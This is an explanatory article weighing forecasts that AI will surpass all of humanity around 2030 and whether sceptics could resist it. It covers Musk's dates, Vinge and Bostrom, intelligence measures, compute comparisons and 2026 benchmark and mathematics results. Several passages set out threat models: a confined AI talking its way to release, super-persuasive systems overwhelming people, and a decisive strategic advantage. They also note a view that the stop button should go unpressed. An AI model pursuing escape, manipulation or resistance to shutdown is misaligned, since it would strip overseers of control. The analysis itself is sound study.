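# Will AI surpass all of humanity in intelligence, and could people who distrust it resist?

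## The claim and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that requires thought when people do it, such as proving theorems, writing software or holding a conversation. Several prominent developers and commentators predict that these systems will soon surpass the most capable human, and some predict that they will surpass all of humanity combined around 2030. Some conclude from this that people who distrust AI will be unable to judge it, argue with it or stop it. That conclusion could be wrong even if the forecast is right, so each needs its own evidence.

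An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. To train a model, the developer runs it on huge amounts of text or practice tasks and adjusts the parameters little by little until its outputs improve. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Alignment is the work of making a model pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models. Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought, which is a lower bar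 than exceeding all of humanity working together.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and owns a frontier AI lab through SpaceX, has repeatedly predicted when AI will surpass human intelligence. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, according to Inquirer Tech's *Elon Musk* (2024). He gave new dates on a podcast in September 2025, reported in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025), and again at Davos in January 2026, in a session whose transcript the World Economic Forum published. He returned to the subject in an exchange on X in June 2026, covered in Dunya News' *AI technology will soon surpass human intelligence, predicts Musk*. In an interview with the editor of *The Economist* a month later, he guessed "roughly five years",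 according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

| Musk's statement | AI smarter than any one person | AI smarter than all people together | Years until AI passes all people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, post | 2025 (passed) | 2029 | about 5 | Inquirer Tech |
| September 2025, podcast | 2026 | 2030 | 4 to 5 | Storyboard18 |
| January 2026, Davos | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 | about 5 | World Economic Forum |
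| June 2026, exchange on X | no date | 2030 or 2031 | 4 to 5 | Dunya News |
| July 2026, interview | no date | about 2031 | about 5 | *Elon Musk on AI* |

One of these dates, 2025, has passed, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, counts that prediction as a failure. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) also says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply. A statement by Sam Altman is better evidence because, as chief executive of OpenAI, he has a commercial reason to say the opposite. He said in November 2026 that at the start of the year AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists. If he is right, Musk's date was too early.

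On 31 August 2026 Musk posted a new forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus treats this as the 2024 forecast with the year changed. That is slightly unfair, since the new forecast leaves out physical work and covers every digital task, but the date for AI overtaking individual humans has clearly moved back by about two years.

Musk's date for AI overtaking all of humanity has also moved, from 2029 in March 2024 to about 2031 in July 2026, staying roughly five years ahead of whenever he was speaking. Fortune reported that he was "confident" of 2030 in January 2026, but by July he said only that it "may" happen. These shifts make his forecasts a poor guide to the year, but they are much weaker evidence that the event will never happen. When Fortune (2024) covered a similar forecast in April 2024, it listed some of his earlier misses: self-driving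 Teslas that he repeatedly said were imminent, a flight to Mars by 2024, and the Cybertruck, which did arrive, but more than two years late.

The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarks that Musk's optimism conveniently serves his interests, because his companies are building both the software and the robots that are supposed to take over most work. Marcus says more bluntly that the forecasts drive up share prices. Musk's financial interest has no bearing on whether the claim is true, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources, and systematic forecasts do exist.

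A more basic difficulty is that Musk has not always forecast the same thing. In the April 2024 interview, as Marcus quotes it, he predicted that the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed all humans in five years. In October of that year, Fortune (2024) reported, he predicted that AI would be able to do what all humans can do combined about three years after it could do anything a single human can. By July 2026 his forecast was about "the sum of human intelligence". AI could surpass humanity in amount of calculation, range of tasks and total intelligence in quite different years, and there is no agreed way to measure total intelligence.

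Asked in the July interview to look ten years ahead, Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in charge. He compared them to chimpanzees, which nobody can imagine ruling over people. He was cheerful about this, saying that the most likely outcome was abundance for all and that people probably should not press a stop button even if one existed. He added that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to.

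### Two different claims

Other people who sound as if they agree with Musk are often claiming less. Noah Smith, who writes about economics, argued in February 2026 in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) that humans are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth, or soon won't be. His evidence is that AI can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve outstanding mathematical problems unaided and earn top marks in graduate courses, none of which most people can do. This compares AI with individual people, not with all eight billion of them plus their universities, firms and libraries. Smith concedes that intelligence has no single indisputable measure, but answers that AI can surpass people without working the way they do, as a submarine outpaces any fish without paddling fins.

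Smith's conclusion is still nearly as strong as Musk's. He likens the future to sleeping next to a tiger, and writes in his subtitle that humanity's destiny is "(mostly) out of our hands". He argues that a pet strong enough to kill its owner is dangerous whatever its temper. That seems right, but people can resist something dangerous, and they already keep tigers in zoos.

At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, Altman said that AI is now "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists. This again compares AI with individuals, and "mostly" allows for exceptions. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter*, mocks the remark and recalls that OpenAI advertised "PhD-level" intelligence in 2025, when its model plainly lacked it. Landymore concedes, however, that the description more or less came true in 2026, and cites OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,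 a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Altman's conclusion was the opposite of Musk's. He said that because AI has become so able, it is more urgent that people stay in control of the future.

Altman came closer to the claim about all of humanity in February 2026, when he said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Most of the capacity outside data centres is in human brains, so this amounts to Musk's forecast with an earlier date, but stated as a possibility.

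### Where the idea comes from

The argument dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on building one early. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

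Good's condition is where Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, parted from him. A machine of that kind would no more be humanity's tool, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied, than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He gave separate reasons why people could not prevent it or contain it:

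- Every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Progress would go on even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.
- Physical confinement would fail. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release.
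- Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

These arguments are not equally strong. The confinement argument assumes that the people confining an AI will keep taking its advice. The competition argument rests on a political assumption, that governments cannot agree among themselves or cannot enforce what they agree. Vinge granted that what he predicted might never happen if brains turned out to compute far more than most people supposed. He also wrote that humans, as the initiators, are free to set the starting conditions.

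Neither man compared AI with humanity as a whole. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) did, describing a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond "biological humanity as a whole". Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence*, which also distinguished several forms superintelligence might take. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) summarizes the book's central analogy: the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on the machine. The summary adds that humans, unlike gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move. In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom told an interviewer that a sane and coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence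 until it knew how to build it safely. He clearly thought postponement was physically possible, but doubted that humanity was sane and coordinated enough to do it.

The belief that nobody can resist therefore comes from Vinge much more than from Good or Bostrom. All three expected machines to become more intelligent than people, but they disagreed about what people could do beforehand.

### The argument in five steps

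Set out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. AI will surpass humanity as a whole.
2. It will do so quickly, within years, leaving little time to prepare.
3. The intelligence gap, meaning the difference in problem-solving ability between the AI and the people who would have to judge or oppose it, will give the AI power over them.
4. People cannot judge a system that exceeds them.
5. People who distrust AI therefore cannot turn their distrust into effective resistance.

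Musk has come close to stating the last two himself. In July 2026 he said it is "quite difficult" for a government official without deep technical understanding to know whether a company should release a model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He was speaking of current models and officials, and he proposed review by competing labs, so he evidently believes that some humans can still judge. In October he predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people (gamers' slang for beating an opponent with a single blow), and that he might be among them. If he is right, being wary would give people little protection, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out that he gave no evidence.

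The conclusion that people could not resist depends on whether AI would be far ahead of them in the abilities that matter in a conflict. It does not require AI to literally surpass all of humanity in intelligence. An AI well short of that level might be impossible to resist if it controlled enough, and even one beyond it might be harmless if people could cut off its electricity.

Speed matters because a slow rise would let people oppose each generation of systems while they still understood it. One important exception is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as they rely more on AI, without any sudden event to alarm them.

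The conclusion that people could not resist requires AI to have power as well as superior intelligence. If a system out-thinks everyone but depends on people for chips, electricity and permission to act, they can still refuse it. Bostrom calls the extreme form of such power a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else.

People who cannot judge an AI's proposals can still resist by refusing them all, just as a patient who knows no surgery can still decline an operation. But they cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, so they cannot choose which to trust. Refusal may also have serious drawbacks, and a sufficiently persuasive system might talk people out of it.

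The five steps also assume, without saying so, that resistance starts only after AI has pulled ahead. Opponents who act earlier face human companies, investors and governments rather than a superior AI. Showing that early resistance fails too requires Vinge's argument from competition, which is separate from the comparison with chimpanzees. Musk also relies on that argument. When he said in July 2026 that he could not stop AI, no AI had yet exceeded humanity by his own dates. The obstacle he described was momentum. He had helped to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and ended up speeding up the race, and MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* quotes him as concluding that "all roads lead to acceleration".

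"Cannot be resisted" is also ambiguous, because the resistance could come from individuals, movements or states. A person may try to avoid AI or withstand its persuasion. A movement may try to slow the companies through protest, boycotts, lawsuits and votes. States may regulate AI, ban it or sign treaties, and they have police and armies to back them. Musk's remark about being one-shotted concerns individuals and Vinge's claim about frightened governments concerns states, so evidence for one doesn't support the other. Someone with no defence against a persuasive machine could still live under a government that forbids building it, though a government that wants such a ban could fail because its rivals don't want one.

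## What "smarter than all of humanity" could mean

"Smarter than all of humanity" can mean that an AI knows more than any person, that it outperforms the best person in every field, or that it outperforms all people working together with their institutions and tools. Musk usually predicts that AI will surpass all people combined, while Smith and Altman mostly compare it with individuals.

The easiest standard for an AI to meet is knowing more than any person. Someone who reads a book a week for sixty years finishes about 3,000 books. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of 150 million books. A model retains only part of its training text, but that part covers more fields than anybody could study. Knowledge alone gives a model little power, just as a national library has little power despite holding more than any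 person knows.

Beating the best person in every field is much harder, because the claim is false if any human stays ahead in even one field. Superintelligence is a slightly looser standard, since it allows a few such exceptions. Anyone who argued alone with such a system would face an opponent better at law, chemistry and debate than anyone they could hire.

Outperforming all people together is by far the strongest claim. Humanity can always hand a task to its best person, so an AI that outperforms humanity must also outperform every individual, but the reverse does not follow. In 2015 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. An AI could be a better physicist than each of them and still be unable to do what they did together, including building the detectors.

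People's tools now also include AI. If those tools count as part of humanity's intelligence, an AI has to outperform humanity plus every other AI on the human side, which gets harder each time a better model comes out. Forecasters rarely say whether they count these tools. The distinction matters for resistance because people who oppose one AI system could use another to help them.

### Faster, more numerous or better

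One of the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom estimates that an emulated brain running at ten thousand times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. But one cycle does much less computation than one neuron firing, so a mind running on chips would not necessarily be anywhere near ten million times faster.

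Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing system across many general fields. It does best on problems that can be split into parts. Bostrom suggests that modern humanity already comes close to this by the standards of the Pleistocene, when a few million hunter-gatherers lived in scattered bands.

Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way humans are smarter than other animals. Extra speed may not make up for a lack of quality. Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years.

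The comparison of humans with chimpanzees depends on a difference in the quality of intelligence. If an AI is only fast or numerous, people can in principle follow its reasoning by taking longer or using more people, whereas a chimpanzee can't follow a proof however long it has. Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so the distinction matters most before a fast or numerous system has had time to design one with higher-quality intelligence.

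### Two ways to define the quantity

To say that an AI exceeds humanity in total intelligence, someone has to say what the total is a total of. The most ambitious attempt comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they wanted a formal definition that would fit people and machines alike. They treated intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as:

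Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Here the word means anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, so a person counts.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a market.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale that never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reproduces its behaviour.
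- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. One with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth, so simple environments dominate.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the weighted scores over every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method exists for finding K. Proving that a program is the shortest one requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how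 close they are. As a practical substitute, they drew environments at random, as short programs in a very simple programming language, and scored some basic learning algorithms on them.

The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justified them with Occam's razor, the rule that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection is reasonable, because an agent could score highly in toy environments while failing at politics and medicine, which are not simple. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the score also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and that an unnatural choice of language can overturn the ranking of agents.

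The formula also can't compare an AI with all of humanity, because it is defined for one agent with a single stream of actions and rewards. Eight billion people act separately and want different things, so there is no single reward to add up.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, instead defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough training data. The ARC series of puzzle benchmarks is based on this idea.

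The two definitions can rank the same system differently. By one common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen. Llama 3's training text was about 150,000 times as long. Chollet's measure penalizes the model heavily for that extra text, even where the model knows more and performs better than the child, while Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't take prior experience into account.

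Someone who has to oppose an AI will care mostly about its skill, regardless of what it took to produce that skill. But a conflict between people and an AI would be new to both, so learning efficiency would also be important, because the side that learns from fewer examples adapts sooner.

### What people can do together

In 2010 the organisational psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues published a study in *Science* that tried to measure the intelligence of groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists express as a single general factor. Woolley's team looked for a similar factor in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, varied tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over scarce resources. Among 40 groups of three, one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and predicted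 how well a group then played draughts against a computer. Among 152 further groups the figure was 44%.

The factor depended surprisingly little on the members' own intelligence. Its correlation was 0.15 with the members' average score and 0.19 with the best member's score, where 1 is a perfect match. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from faces (0.26) and worse when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

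Other researchers challenged both findings. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people in 2017 and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that taking turns evenly gave no benefit. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and doubted that a general factor existed. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues answered in 2021 with 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way members worked together again predicted it better than their individual skill did. The larger dataset makes some common factor likely, but how much it depends on members' individual intelligence remains uncertain. A few strangers working together for an afternoon are also a poor model of a civilisation, which has had centuries to divide up its work.

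In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how a society can use more knowledge than any one person in it has. He pointed to knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which ship has spare room, or which customer will wait. No planner can collect all this knowledge because it is scattered among millions of people and changes by the hour. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without knowing why the price rose.

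An AI that reasoned better than everyone would still lack these facts, since nobody can work out by reasoning alone which ship has room. Hayek's obstacle has shrunk, though. Firms connect agents to their stock records and email, and people tell chatbots about their work and lives, so an AI company can see far more of this scattered knowledge than any planner could in 1945. But an AI that gets its knowledge this way depends on people to keep supplying it, which they could stop doing.

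Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. In Polanyi's example, people recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. Similarly, cyclists don't learn to balance from a description. AI can acquire some of this knowledge. Computers now recognise faces very well, and they learned to do it from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Tacit knowledge keeps people ahead of AI only where few recordings of a skill exist, as with much skilled manual work, or where the skill can be learned only by doing it.

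How much a group achieves also depends heavily on how it makes decisions. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, began a game against "the World", a team open to anyone who wanted to vote on Microsoft's gaming site. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

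The World did so well because its voters had organized advice. Four young players published recommendations, and one of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, gathered analysis from strong players and the public forum into a shared record of variations. The voters nearly always followed her advice for about forty moves, but later began to depart from it. At move 58 her recommendation reached the site too late for the vote, and the World chose a move that lost quickly.

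An organised institution would have given different lines of play to different analysts, checked their results and left the final choice to whoever understood the position best. In a vote, a beginner counts as much as a grandmaster, and today's majority may not follow yesterday's plan. "All of humanity working together" could therefore mean humanity as it is, loosely coordinated and often quarrelling, or an ideally organised humanity that has never existed. An AI might surpass humanity as it is, which is what it would actually face, long before it could surpass the ideal version.

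### Counting brains against chips

Musk's April 2024 forecast was about "sentient compute", and raw computing power can at least be compared. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence on how much computing power would match a human brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. His main range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵ each, eight billion brains would total 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second.

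The research group Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier 2026) puts the total at about 20.2 million H100 equivalents on 31 March 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* equates one H100 with 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, using the 8-bit numbers common in AI. The world's AI chips therefore total about 4 × 10²² operations per second, which corresponds to 40 million brains, or half of one percent of humanity.

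Humanity is therefore ahead by a factor of 200. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, as of November 2026. At that rate, AI would reach parity about 5.5 years after March 2026 (ln 200 ÷ ln 2.6). The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's range and for the faster growth that Epoch AI reported in January 2026, about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

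| FLOP per second per brain | Eight billion brains | Multiple of AI compute in March 2026 | Parity if compute grows 2.6 times a year | Parity if it grows 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | 2 | late 2026 | late 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 200 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 20,000 | 2036 | 2034 |

The slower rate is probably the better guide, because Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. On the middle estimate, parity arrives in 2031, the year Musk named in July 2026. The match is weak evidence for his date, because changing the brain estimate by a factor of 100 moves parity by almost five years. Altman's suggestion that data centres might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028 would be correct if a brain performs about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second,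 which is also within Carlsmith's range. Uncertainty about the chips matters much less, because most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way, which shifts the date by five months.

Electricity is a more serious reason to doubt the extrapolation. The largest AI data centre by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which by Epoch AI's figures draws 1,246 megawatts for the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, or about 845 watts each. Parity on the middle estimate takes about 4 billion H100-equivalents. At that efficiency, they would need 3.4 terawatts, close to all the electricity the world now generates. If chips keep getting more efficient and do 40% more calculation per watt each year, the requirement in 2031 would still be around 530 gigawatts, roughly what the United States uses on average. That is physically possible, but it is a lot to build in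 five years.

Even if the chips arrive on time, AI with as much compute as humanity would not necessarily be as intelligent. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which makes an enormous difference. The chips Nvidia sold in 2022 run far better models today than they did then, with the same FLOP. Having more neurons doesn't guarantee more intelligence either. An African elephant's brain has about three times as many as a human's, though most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as powerful as ours, but we have achieved more because of language, writing, schools and laboratories, which a count of FLOP leaves out.

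The count is also inaccurate for the machines. It uses each chip's theoretical peak rate, which real workloads seldom reach. On the other hand, chips have improved faster at running agents than at raw calculation, because running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for compute.

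Some corrections shift the comparison in AI's favour. At any moment about a third of humanity is asleep, and much of a waking brain's work is seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. Very few of the world's eight billion people are working on any given scientific problem. If only deliberate problem-solving counted, machines could catch up years earlier than the middle estimate.

If a brain performs only 10¹³ FLOP per second, the lowest estimate, then AI compute is reaching the total for all human brains around now, in December 2026. Yet Musk still expects AI to need several more years to overtake humanity. Either 10¹³ is too low, or AI can match humanity's compute and still fall well short of its abilities.

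### A country of geniuses

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer would run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In Bostrom's terms, it combines speed and numbers with a modest advantage in quality.

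If each AI mind needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Colossus 2 could run about 2.9 million of them at human speed, roughly the population of Lithuania. It could run only 29,000 at a hundred times human speed, because running minds faster takes chips that could otherwise run more of them. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in the world in 2018. An AI population of 2.9 million would outperform individual people in nearly every field and might well outdo any single university or company, but it would not obviously match all of humanity combined.

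Copies of an AI model have advantages over human experts. Educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in minutes and assign each copy a separate task. One copy can immediately send a useful discovery to all the others as text. The developer can also move copies between projects without the persuasion that is a large part of managing a human institution.

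Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their judgements helps less than combining independent ones. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, showed why majorities can be wiser than their members. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, averaging their judgements is only as reliable as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are only as reliable as about ten independent judges, and adding another million changes almost nothing.

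Developers can give the copies different instructions or mix models from different companies, but the benefit is limited because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Shared errors do less harm where people can reliably check the answers, as in mathematics, because they need only one correct proof among a million attempts. The harm is greatest in matters of judgement, where people have no such check and could mistake a million matching answers for strong evidence.

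Adding more copies also doesn't speed up work that has to happen in order. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967. If a fraction s of a job must proceed one step after another, no number of workers can finish it more than 1/s times faster. Suppose a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for cells to grow. Unlimited geniuses who think instantly would finish it at most ten times faster. Copies that think faster can shorten a long chain of reasoning, which extra copies cannot, but neither makes the cells grow faster.

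Amodei accepts this. He expects his country of geniuses to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speed-up, even though each of its millions of members would think up to a hundred times faster than a person. The limits he lists include slow experiments, missing data, problems too complex to predict, and the need for people's consent and legal permission.

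## How AI compares with people now

As of December 2026, AI knows more than any person. It outperforms the best people in some fields but not all, and it cannot do most of what humanity does collectively. The evidence comes from very different tests, some of which make AI look better or worse than it is.

### Breadth of knowledge

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of about 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected the questions from nearly a thousand specialists. One question requires the model to translate an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script, and another requires it to say how many tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. Each question has a single short answer, so a computer can mark it.

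*Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan and colleagues published in January 2025, excluded questions that the leading models of the time could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. The best model scored 8% on the full set at publication. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of the rise comes from tools. The models of early 2025 answered from memory, while Fable 5.2 could use tools, which in such tests usually means searching the web and running code. Errors in the answer key, however, can lower scores, since a correct answer may be marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and judged that about 29% of the official answers conflicted with published research. The organisers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis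 measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% in October 2026.

A specialist who sat the whole exam would do well on a few dozen questions and have little idea about the rest, even with a search engine. AI has therefore met the easiest standard, which is knowing more than any one person. A high score means a model has nearly caught up with a thousand specialists on questions they chose. Because somebody already knew the answer to every question, the score can't show whether the model would discover anything those specialists didn't know.

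### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest ARC benchmark, tests how well a system copes with something new, using small games that come without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win without wasting moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

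That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The setup is the software around the model, which typically controls how the model receives the game and what it can keep in its notes between moves. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, nearly thirty points lower and below Fable 5.2's 79%. The higher score is the better guide to what AI can do in practice, since a company with a valuable task will adapt its software too, but the standard score is fairer for comparing models with each other.

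Even a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 shows only that the model can match people, because people can solve all the games. But results cited in March as proof that AI couldn't handle novelty no longer supported that claim just eight months later.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the best field for comparing AI with a whole profession, because its open problems are public, many able people have already tried them, and a proof is either right or wrong. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a language model first solved a somewhat famous problem in May 2026. Models solved more in almost every month after that.

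| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart | internal OpenAI model |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed | Claude Fable |
| 1 August | Solutions or major progress on ten long-standing problems | internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
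| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | internal OpenAI model |
| 6 October | 372 groups of related results | internal OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | internal Claude models, with a mathematician |

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that Navier–Stokes was only the second Millennium Prize Problem anyone had solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven problems. The ten results of August were also difficult, but OpenAI put the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, based on its prices for a public model, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

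Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed in August to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of a particular function lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude's attempt did raise the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

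A little over three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis with Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its main library of mathematics certified that both the statement of the hypothesis and its proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement and explains that they ran several independent checkers, written in different programming languages.

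Claude worked on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the mathematician Levent Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he says that he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right counterpart in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the starting point without him. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has been working on a different proof without AI. His manuscript is 940 pages long and by his own account far from ready, so people may also prove the hypothesis without AI, but later.

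OpenAI's October release involved far less human guidance. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single standard prompt, and that the model used an average of three hours' worth of compute for each solution it found. The 372 groups of results are about nine per hundred problems. Most attempts evidently failed, although people had not managed to solve any of these problems before.

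### Counting the solved problems

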